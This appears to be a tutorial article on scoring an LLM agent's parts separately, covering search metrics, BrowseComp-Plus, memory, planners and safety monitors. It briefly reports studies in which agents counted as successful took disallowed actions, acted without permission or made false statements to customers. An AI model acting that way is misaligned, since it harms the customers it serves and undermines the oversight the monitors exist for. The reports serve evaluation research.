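# How to Evaluate the Parts of an LLM Agent Separately: Retrieval, Plans, Safety Monitors and Memory

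## The parts of an agent and why one score cannot describe them

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model usually works with other parts, such as a search tool that finds documents, a planner (often the same model with a different prompt) that decides what to do and in what order, a memory store that keeps records across conversations, and a safety monitor that checks actions before they run. Most people who build agents grade them by an end-to-end score, such as the share of tasks completed, which measures only the final result. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, cite an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied almost entirely on overall accuracy or success rates. The alternative is a component score, which measures one part's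 output separately from the final result.

*Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Sparck Jones, 1994) had already described the choice between testing a whole system and testing its components as a tradeoff for natural language processing (NLP). Testing a whole system is the least problematic kind of evaluation but also the least analytic, because it shows whether the system works and gives little help in fixing it. Testing one component gives that help but risks holding the component to a standard it doesn't need to meet.

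### A refund assistant in four parts

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant that handles refunds. A customer, Maria, writes that the $240 coffee machine she bought 40 days ago has broken and she wants her money back. The shop's handbook allows refunds for 30 days, or 60 for members, and a manager must approve any refund above $200. Maria is a member. Last month she told the assistant that she had closed her old bank card and opened a new one.

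| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Ground truth for scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | A query, such as "refund time limit" | A ranked list of handbook documents | Relevance labels: which documents bear on the query |
| Planner | The request, the policies, the available tools | An ordered list of steps | A program that checks plans, or a reference plan |
| Memory store | Past conversations | Records the agent reads back later | A record of what memory should hold at each point |
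| Safety monitor | A proposed action and its context | Allow or block | Actions that people have labelled harmless or dangerous |

Ground truth is the reference against which an evaluator scores an output, and each part of an agent needs its own. A correct search result for Maria contains the current refund policy and the membership terms, but not last year's policy, which reads almost the same. To score the search, somebody must first mark the relevant documents in the handbook. Those labels can't be used to score the plan, which depends on the order of its steps. A correct plan looks up the purchase and the membership, gets the manager's approval, and only then pays the refund. The two lookups can happen in either order, so comparing every plan with a single reference would mark some good plans wrong. It is better to use a program that checks any plan against the shop's rules, if somebody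 can write one.

The ground truth for memory needs dates, because the old card was correct until Maria's message arrived and outdated afterwards. Labels for the safety monitor have to cover both the action and its circumstances. For example, a $240 payment is harmless if it goes to Maria's new card after the manager approves, but harmful if it goes to a stranger's card.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

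The standard counts are easiest to show with the safety monitor. Suppose it classifies 1,000 proposed actions, of which people have labelled 50 dangerous and 950 harmless. Each classification falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Dangerous action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 40 (true positives, TP) | 38 (false positives, FP) |
| Monitor lets it through | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 912 (true negatives, TN) |

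Four rates follow from it:

- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 40/78, or 51%.
- Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50, or 80%.
- False positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless actions that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 38/950, or 4%.
- False negative rate (FNR), the share of dangerous actions that it lets through: FN / (TP + FN) = 10/50, or 20%. This always equals one minus recall.

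Even with an FPR of only 4%, nearly half the flags are false alarms, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones nineteen to one. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are dangerous. Accuracy is misleading here because this monitor gets 95.2% of its verdicts right, barely more than the 95.0% a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

Precision and recall also apply to search. If three handbook documents are relevant to Maria's request and the tool returns five documents, including two of those three, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3. FPR is not very useful here because thousands of irrelevant pages would keep it near zero whatever the tool returned. Search also has its own ranking metrics. For a memory store, the evaluator counts stored facts. These metrics suit plans badly, because a plan with nine correct steps out of ten is useless to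 the shop if the step it gets wrong is the manager's approval.

### Inspecting a part, or judging it by the answer

*Evaluation of NLP Systems* (Resnik and Lin, 2010) distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which compares a system's output directly with criteria set in advance, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the output's effect on a task outside the system. In the paper's example, a component of a search engine breaks sentences into subject, relation and object. The intrinsic test compares its output with an answer key. The extrinsic test checks whether users' questions get better answers when the search engine uses the component than when it uses a rival or none.

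That swap ties the result to the component. Without it, a grade on the final answer measures the whole agent. According to *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks for agent memory grade the agent's answers to questions and treat the grade as a measure of memory.

Such a grade can hide a fault in one part or lead a developer to blame the wrong part. If the refund assistant's memory store still lists Maria's closed card as current, but she mentions the new one in her message, the model can use that and the run counts as a success. The stale record remains, and could cause a failure the next time she doesn't mention her card. In another case, the store holds the new card under "bank details", but a look-up for "refund destination" fails to match it, so the model uses the card in the order history and the refund goes to the wrong place. A developer who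 sees only the failed refund may start rewriting a memory store whose contents were correct. Toma and colleagues call the first pattern LLM compensation and the second a retrieval bottleneck. They liken intrinsic evaluation to unit testing in software, which checks one module before the whole program is run.

The same applies outside memory. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, describes a mathematics agent that reaches the right number through errors that cancel out, and a coding agent whose correct program scores zero because execution times out.

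In recorded runs, agents sometimes fail after a memory helped them and succeed after a memory misdirected them. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) followed individual memories through 8,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Agents with memory systems resolved almost the same share of issues as agents without, within 0.4 percentage points. That score doesn't show whether the memories were relevant or whether agents used them. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's output) therefore rated each memory for relevance, use and effect, with access to the reference solution. Most of the memories delivered to the agents were irrelevant, and agents ignored between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. The memories that agents did act on helped far more often than they misdirected. Still, 23.2% of the runs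 with beneficial use failed, and 5 of the 16 runs with harmful use succeeded, though 16 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

### Several scores from the same runs

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) scored the parts of one agent system separately. The system manages cloud servers and runs on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They wrote three scenarios with synthetic data and ran each three times.

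| Scenario | Task completion | Tools in the right order | Policy adherence | Recall of memory look-ups | LLM judge, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut server costs by 30% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 37.9% | 72% |
| Close off exposed storage | 100% | 33% | 100% | 13.1% | 85% |
| Diagnose a slow payment service | 33% | 53% | 0% | 50.7% | 100% |

In the cost-cutting scenario, the agent scored 100% on tool order but only 33% on policy adherence. This 67-point gap between scores from the same runs is decent evidence that neither can stand in for the other. It is weak evidence that good tool use hid dangerous behavior, because the policy adherence score in this study records only whether the agent looked up policy guidance before acting, not whether it followed that guidance. Task completion was also zero, because the agent stopped to ask permission before shutting servers down, which is arguably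 what a careful agent should do.

The storage scenario is the better example of success hiding a fault. The agent closed the exposed storage every time, but it made few of the memory look-ups it should have made and often acted before diagnosing the problem. The LLM judge gave full marks to the payment scenario, even though the logs showed one completion in three and no policy look-ups. With three runs per scenario, a figure of 33% may rest on a single run, so the exact values deserve little weight.

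Larger studies support this. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, a different paper with the same main title, examined three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service that includes refund requests. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as a disallowed action or a false statement to the customer. Excluding these runs also changed the ranking of models. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 completed 68% of tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%, but they completed only 16% and 27% without a violation. An LLM judge found the violations, and the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand, confirming about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This check measures the judge's precision, but its recall is unknown, so the true share of successes with violations could be higher.

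Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, kept LLM judges out of the grading. Their agents help simulated patients get care, and a program checks at every action whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence. Across 14 recent models and 1,974 runs, 921 runs reached every required outcome, and 254 of those (28%) broke a rule on the way, most often by acting without permission. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and did so cleanly in 52.5%. The researchers also gave two models a verified route through each case. Clean passes rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. So these models could carry out a good plan and had trouble finding one, a diagnosis that no pass rate could have supplied by itself. (Replacing a part's output with a correct one in this way is gold substitution.)

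### Why the whole agent still needs a test

Maria wants $240 on the right card and doesn't care about the search tool's recall. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, treat task completion as essential, though they grant that it gives little insight into failures. They compare evaluating a language model to examining an engine, and evaluating an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

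Adding up component scores also doesn't predict how well the whole agent will do. If a pipeline needs all four of its parts to be right, and each is independently right 90% of the time, the pipeline is right about 66% of the time. Sometimes the whole does better than its parts suggest. Resnik and Lin give the example of searching documents in a foreign language. Translation little better than word for word still yields results about as good as search within one language, because documents and queries express the same ideas in several words.

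A part of an agent can work when tested alone and still fail when combined with the others. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that agents running on Opus 4.6 solved the last stage, a statistical comparison, as a separate task, but no configuration passed that stage when running the whole pipeline. The researchers then supplied correct data for one weak earlier stage, tracking body movements, and the last stage still failed in every trial.

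Adding parts can lower the final score. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered multi-step questions with different combinations of components. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) over ten random seeds was 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with every component switched on. Stronger models may do better with all the components, but *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) found a milder version of the effect in a coding agent. Improvements to memory, tools and middleware gained a total of 11.1 percentage points when each was tested alone, while the full set of changes gained 7.3. The paper attributes this to several parts pushing the agent towards the same final re-checks, which used up its turns.

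The safety monitor also interacts with the planner. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against written policy. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the gate raised task success, apparently because the agent could replan and still finish the task correctly after the gate blocked a forbidden change. On the retail tasks, the effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. A confusion matrix for the gate would not show these effects on task success, since the gain depends on what the planner does after a block.

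Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that an end-to-end score reflects the software around the model, the environment, the evaluator and the computing budget, as well as the model. Comparing models under one fixed set-up measures something different from comparing complete products, even when both are called agent performance.

Surveys of the field mostly propose testing agents in layers. Mishra and colleagues put component tests at the bottom, then tests of the trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent takes), then tests of the system's outcome, cost and speed. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division in commercial evaluation tools and a weakness at each level. Final-response scores are easy to produce but give little help in finding the cause of a failure.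 Single-step scores don't account for how steps affect each other. Comparing a whole trajectory with a reference path penalizes agents that find another valid route.

The practitioner's guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* (hamel.dev) recommends measuring end-to-end success first and noting the first upstream failure in each bad run, then scoring individual steps in the workflows that fail most. It suggests a table with the last successful step in the rows and the first failed step in the columns, which makes clusters of failures easy to see. In the refund assistant, a cluster between "policy found" and "approval requested" would suggest checking the planner first. The table shows where a run went wrong but does not prove what caused the failure. Yehudai and colleagues note that current tools can compare two versions of an agent side by side but cannot yet attribute a difference in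 outcome to a particular step or decision.

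## Scoring the search tool of a research agent: BrowseComp-Plus

A research agent is an LLM agent that answers hard questions by searching many times and reading what it finds. It is difficult to change its search tool and keep the rest the same, because most research agents search the live web, where pages appear and disappear and search companies don't disclose how they rank results. So an agent's score can change from one month to the next even though nobody has changed the agent.

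*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. In one question, the agent must find the title of a publication from the latest date it could have been published, three subjects it mentions, and one fact about each of two of its three authors. The answer is the title of an article on the science of bread making.

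With the documents fixed, researchers can give two agents the same search tool, or give one agent several search tools in turn. People can also label the relevant documents in advance, which nobody could do for the whole web. The conference version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark answers leak onto the web, where an agent may look them up. A fixed collection is somewhat less realistic, since it holds only plain text and leaves out interactive pages and multimedia. The difficulty seems similar, though. GPT-5 answered 59.9% of the questions with Google's search, and 55.9% or 70.1% with the fixed collection, depending on the retriever (the program that picks documents for a query).

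### Labelling the evidence and the distractors

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages. For the remaining 1,005 questions, 14 university students marked the text that justified each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If the documents weren't enough, a student had to search for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. When the students checked samples of each other's labels, they agreed over 80% of the time on average.

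The documents needed to answer a question are its evidence documents, and each question has 6.1 on average. About half of these (2.9 per question) are gold documents, which contain the final answer, though not necessarily word for word. For example, if a question asks how many papers somebody has published, a page listing seven papers counts as gold even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it.

BrowseComp-Plus includes hard negatives so that the evidence isn't too easy to find. These are documents that resemble the evidence but are presumed not to answer the question. To collect them, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and Google returned up to 100 results for each query, which gave about 76 negatives per question. In the refund example, last year's refund policy would be a hard negative for Maria's request. The paper describes no human check of the negatives, so some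 of them may be relevant but unlabeled.

Chen and colleagues also tested the labels by gold substitution. They gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents for each question, so it didn't need to search, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. For the rest, annotators confirmed that the documents supported the right answer. The labelled documents are therefore sufficient to answer the questions, but other documents in the collection might be too.

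### Recall, reciprocal rank and NDCG

Suppose the shop has labelled three handbook documents as relevant to Maria's request: the current refund policy, the membership terms and the rule on managers' approval. Two search tools each return a ranked list of five documents. Ranking A has relevant documents at ranks 2 and 5, while ranking B has only one, at rank 1.

Recall@k is recall counted over the first k results only:

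Recall@k = (relevant documents in the first k results) / (all relevant documents)

Ranking A has a Recall@5 of 2/3, or 0.67, and ranking B has 1/3, or 0.33. The order of the five results doesn't affect Recall@5.

Reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant result:

Reciprocal rank = 1 / (rank of the first relevant result)

The reciprocal rank is 1/2 for ranking A, 1 for ranking B, and 0 for a ranking with no relevant result. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries. A tool that produced ranking A for one query and ranking B for another would have an MRR of 0.75.

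Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes both the number of relevant results and their positions into account. Each result has a gain, which with binary labels is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other. Dividing the gain by a logarithm of the rank gives less credit to results further down, and adding up the results gives the discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

DCG@k = sum over ranks i = 1 to k of gain(i) / log₂(i + 1)

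The divisor is 1 at rank 1, so a relevant document there earns full credit. At ranks 2 to 5 it earns 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Ranking A has a DCG of 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02, and ranking B has a DCG of 1. These totals are hard to compare between queries, because a query with more relevant documents allows a higher total. NDCG therefore divides by the DCG of the best possible ranking, known as the ideal DCG (IDCG):

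NDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

The best ranking here has the three relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, so its DCG is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| NDCG@5 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

A scores higher on recall, B scores higher on reciprocal rank, and the two nearly tie on NDCG. Reciprocal rank suits a search where one good document is enough, such as looking up the shop's opening hours. Recall suits a reader who needs several documents and will read all k results. Maria's refund depends on all three documents, so A serves her better, although it still misses one. NDCG suits searches with several useful documents where the reader may stop early or have room for only a few. The near-tie depends on NDCG's discount, which is a convention. If the divisor were the rank itself, A's DCG would be 0.7 and B's would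 still be 1.

Relevance can also be graded. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) uses a common formula in which a document of grade r has a gain of 2^r − 1, so grades 0, 1 and 2 give gains of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the refund policy has grade 2 and the other two documents have grade 1, which makes the ideal DCG 3 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 4.13. Ranking B's NDCG then depends heavily on which relevant document it ranks first. It is 3/4.13, or 0.73, if that document is the refund policy, but only 0.24 if it is the membership terms. Ranking A scores 0.55 with the policy at rank 2 and one of the other documents at rank 5.

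A search reported in *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (2026) shows how far the metrics can diverge. All five papers that the tool returned were relevant, so precision and reciprocal rank were both 1. NDCG@5 was 0.588, because the list fell short of the best possible order, and Recall@5 was 0.5. Five relevant results and a recall of 0.5 imply ten relevant papers, so 0.5 was the highest recall a list of five could reach. In BrowseComp-Plus, Recall@5 likewise can't reach 1 for any question with more than five evidence documents.

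### Changing the retriever and keeping the agent

Chen and colleagues first tested the retrievers without an agent, using the full text of each question as the query. BM25, a method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The others are dense retrievers, which turn the query and the documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. The scores below show, as percentages, how well each retriever found the evidence documents.

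| Retriever | NDCG@10 | Recall@5 | Recall@100 | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 20.3 | 14.5 | 47.7 | 76.7 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 43.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 14.0 | 9.8 | 40.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 8.0 | 6.2 | 26.5 | 59.7 |
| BM25 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 13.7 |

They then gave ten language models, all of them now old, a search tool that returned five results per query. To save money, the tool showed only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. An LLM judge compared the final answers with the correct ones. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is the result with BM25 and the second is the result with Qwen3-Embed-8B. Recall here is the share of evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point while working on a question.

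| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% → 70.1% | 61.7% → 79.0% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% → 63.5% | 56.6% → 73.2% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% → 35.4% | 16.4% → 36.9% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% → 36.1% | 23.0% → 50.8% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% → 42.9% | 35.5% → 52.6% | 19.5 → 18.4 |
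| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% → 10.4% | 3.1% → 7.8% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

All ten models answered more questions correctly with the dense retriever. The seven commercial models also searched slightly less, by 0.8 to 2.0 searches per question. With 830 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as GPT-5's 14 points, and since the model, prompt and documents stayed the same, the retriever is the obvious cause. But the search tool shouldn't get credit for all of GPT-5's 70.1%, because GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions from memory when it couldn't search. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

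BM25 did poorly partly because of its settings. Its parameter k₁ controls how much repeated words keep adding to a document's score, and b controls how strongly the score corrects for the document's length. The usual defaults suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average over 5,000 words. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, compared default and tuned settings on 100 of the questions, with GPT-5.4 as the agent both times. Tuning raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The number of tool calls hardly changed (22.6 before and 23.1 after), so a better retriever doesn't always save searches. The researchers chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other collections.

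With GPT-5, Hsu and colleagues' BM25 agent answered 74.6% of all 830 questions correctly, slightly more than the original GPT-5 agent with the dense retriever. This comparison is less controlled, because the new agent also had tools for browsing long result lists and opening whole documents. When Hsu and colleagues regraded the original agent's answers with a newer LLM judge, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.0%, so differences of two or three points between papers may come from the judge. The original experiment still shows that the retriever matters, but it only compared a dense retriever with BM25 at its default settings, each returning five results.

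Later work has kept the design. *AgentIR* (2026) and *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) both test several retrievers inside the same agent. In *CORE* (2026), adding a finer second stage to the search tool raised one agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 62.6% to 70.8%. But the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) finds that such designs appear mainly in research on evaluation, while most studies of search agents rely on end-to-end scores.

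### Where relevance labels come from, and what happens when one is missing

The most trusted labels come from people who read a document and decide whether it helps with the query. But people can't read every document for every query. In BrowseComp-Plus, 830 questions and 100,195 documents make 83 million pairs. Most test collections for search engines therefore use pooling, the standard method at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The organizers run several search systems, merge the top results of each into a pool, and have human assessors judge the documents in the pool. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

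Suppose the shop's handbook has a fourth useful document, a help page that restates the refund policy, and the assessors never saw it. Ranking B has this page at rank 3. Without a label, the page counts as an error, and B gets the scores in the table above. With the label, B has found two of four relevant documents, so its recall rises from 0.33 to 0.50 and its NDCG from 0.47 to 0.59. Ranking A missed the page, so its recall falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and its NDCG from 0.48 to 0.40. The missing label had put A ahead of B on NDCG when B should have been ahead.

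Gaps like this are common. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, pooled the top ten results of 25 retrieval systems for 3,657 queries from seven established datasets. They found 29,824 relevant passages without labels, compared with 6,976 that had them. On average, 17% of a system's top ten results were relevant passages scored as errors under the original labels, with a range of 6.5% to 22.3% across systems. The share tended to be higher for newer systems, because they find passages that the systems used to build the original pool missed. Adding the missing labels changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems.

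Labelling on this scale is affordable only because language models do most of it, but a single model can accept too many irrelevant passages. On 700 passages with expert labels, one model recognized 97.5% of the relevant passages but only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones. Ban and colleagues had two copies of the model start from opposite positions and criticize each other's arguments. They accepted a label when the copies agreed within two rounds and sent the other 3.5% of cases to people. Averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages, the agreed labels were right 95.2% of the time. Majority votes of three crowd workers were right 93.8% of the time. The models were given the correct answer, which makes the job easier than judging relevance from the query alone.

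Labels are likely to be missing among hard negatives, since a document that closely resembles the evidence may well contain it. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines false misses, which are searches that count as failures under the labels even though an LLM judge found the answer in the results. In the data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, documents collected as hard negatives held the answer in 63% to 69% of the false misses. Chen and colleagues collected their negatives by searching for parts of each question, which could cause the same problem, and they acknowledge that some relevant documents may still be unlabelled. They also warn that the evidence may be biased towards pages that o3 finds easily.

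Adding documents to a collection creates the same difficulty. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million unlabelled web pages, and the NDCG@10 of Qwen3-Embed-8B fell from 20.3% to 16.4%. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because useful new pages would be scored as errors. But an agent running on Qwen3-32B also answered fewer questions with this retriever (7.1%, down from 10.4%), so the new pages probably did make retrieval worse. The three retrievers in this test stayed in the same order, but rankings can change as a collection grows. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested complete search set-ups on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents, and the set-up that led on small collections trailed by 13.7% on NDCG@10 at the largest size. A shop with a large handbook should therefore test its search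 on the whole handbook.

Recall depends on complete labels more than the other metrics do. Precision for a list of five requires judging only those five documents. Reciprocal rank requires judging results only down to the first relevant one, and NDCG@5 requires knowing the five best documents for the query. Recall requires knowing every relevant document, including those no system has found, because its denominator counts them all. If the handbook had ten documents relevant to Maria's request, ranking A's recall would be 0.2 instead of 0.67, while its precision would still be 0.4. Missing labels can therefore make recall look too high as well as too low.

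*How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) points out that the number of relevant documents in a large, changing collection is usually unknown. One way to estimate it is capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one search system finds 12 relevant documents, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The estimate assumes that the two systems search independently. Similar systems tend to find the same documents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

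### One query or a whole run

Recall@k, MRR and NDCG all describe one ranked list per query. An agent that searches 20 times produces 20 lists, from queries it wrote itself. Suppose the refund assistant makes three searches and each finds one of the three relevant documents. Every search has a recall of 0.33, and so does the average. If the searches found three different documents, the assistant has everything it needs. If they found the same document three times, it is still missing two. Recall over the whole run tells these cases apart, because it merges the results of all the searches and counts each document once:

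Run recall = (relevant documents retrieved by at least one search) / (all relevant documents)

Scoring each search against the labels for the whole question can also underrate a good query. A search for "membership terms" gets a recall of only 0.33 even when it ranks the right document first. Scoring it properly requires separate labels for each piece of information the agent needs. MRR and NDCG have no obvious equivalent for a whole run, because the merged results have no single order.

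The two ways of scoring can give very different results for the same retriever. With the full question as its query, BM25 found 1.2% of the evidence in its first five results. GPT-5, using the same BM25 and about 23 searches of its own, found 61.7%. Run recall also depends on the agent, and it ranged from 2.6% to 61.7% across the ten models that used BM25. It varies with a single model's reasoning effort too. With Qwen3-Embed-8B as the retriever, gpt-oss-120B found 22.5% of the evidence at low effort, with 2.2 searches per question, and 52.6% at high effort, with 18.4. Run recall can therefore rank retrievers only when the agent stays the same.

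Recall also depends on which documents count as retrieved. In the agent that Hsu and colleagues built, each search fetches up to 1,000 documents but at first shows the model excerpts from only five. They calculated recall at three points.

| Model (all with tuned BM25) | Evidence fetched | Evidence shown in excerpts | Evidence opened or cited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
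| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 69.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched almost equal shares of the evidence, but GPT-5.5 saw far more of it. Fetching more documents raises recall but doesn't necessarily help the model, which may never see the extra documents. When the researchers increased the number of documents fetched per search from 5 to 1,000 with GPT-5.4, the share of evidence fetched rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, while the share shown to the model started at 70.5% and never passed 74.7%. *ITER* (2026) similarly separates the evidence an agent retrieved from the evidence it opened, and *Harness-1* (2026) separates everything the agent came across from the set it kept at the end.

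Repetition is another problem, because ten documents that state the same fact are little more useful than one. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* penalizes repetition within a single list by using α-nDCG, a variant of nDCG, with α set to 0.5. A second passage on the same aspect of the question then gets half the credit, and a third gets a quarter.

To score whole runs, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, count facts instead of documents. They moved 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, some of them reworded, to a collection of 553 million web documents. Language models did most of the labelling, which identified 11,450 relevant documents, about 143 per question. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved only 12.1% of these documents but answered 85.0% of the questions. The researchers also divided each question into the facts its answer depends on, and the model found at least one supporting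 document for 75.5% of these facts. This figure describes what the search achieved much better than 12.1% does, but it still doesn't account for every correct answer, because the model could answer 52.5% of the questions without searching.

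## Do retrieval scores predict answers when a language model reads the results?

Recall, MRR and NDCG come from research on search engines for people. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads the retrieved passages and uses them to write an answer. A developer who chooses a search tool by its NDCG therefore assumes that a ranking that is good for a person is also good for a model. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is wrong about how both rank and irrelevant passages affect a model.

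NDCG gives less credit for relevant passages lower in the list. This suits a person, who may stop before the end, but a model receives all the passages in one prompt. Position can still affect the model's answers. When Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered best with the passage near the start or the end, whereas NDCG fell steadily as the passage moved down.

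NDCG also scores every irrelevant passage as zero, since a person can skim past it, but a model may take a wrong answer from it. The most harmful passages are distractors, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, like the hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus. The researchers gave six models questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, each with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with strong distractors than with weak ones, although NDCG, MRR, precision and recall are the same in both conditions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 78.7% with strong distractors and 87.8% with weak ones.

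### Scoring passages by their effect on the model

Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), the metric that Trappolini and colleagues propose, depends on how each passage affects the reader, meaning the model that will read it. Scoring a passage takes three steps:

1. An LLM judge that knows the correct answer labels the passage relevant (R = 1) if it contains the information needed to answer, and irrelevant (R = −1) otherwise.
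2. The reader gets the question and this passage alone, with an instruction to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The evaluator records the probability that it declines, P(decline).
3. The passage's utility is u = R × (1 − P(decline)).

A relevant passage has a utility near 1 if the model readily answers from it, and near 0 if the text is so convoluted that the model declines to answer. An irrelevant passage has a utility near 0 if the model correctly declines, and near −1 if it answers anyway.

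For a list of k passages, UDCG combines the positive and negative utilities:

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities) / k + γ × (sum of negative utilities) / k )

The weight γ, which the researchers set to 1/3, determines how much distraction counts. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 1/3, UDCG ranges only from 0.42 to 0.73, so it is useful for comparing lists but doesn't estimate accuracy.

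Suppose a customer asks how many days members have to request a refund, and the search returns three passages: the membership terms (utility 0.9), last year's policy (−0.8) and the shop's opening hours (−0.05). UDCG is σ(0.30 − 0.09), or 0.55. Replacing last year's policy with another unrelated page (−0.05) raises UDCG to σ(0.30 − 0.01), or 0.57, but leaves NDCG unchanged.

A second version of the metric learns a separate weight for each position in the list, so it can reflect a reader's preference for some positions. It needs training data and a new set of weights for each list length.

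### How well UDCG predicts answers

The main test used six open models, all now old, and five question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, NoMIRACL and the biomedical BioASQ. For each question, the researchers drew ten random sets of five passages from the top 25 search results, and each model answered from each set. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each metric reproduced that order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table gives each model's average over the five datasets.

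| Reader | NDCG | Precision | UDCG | UDCG with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

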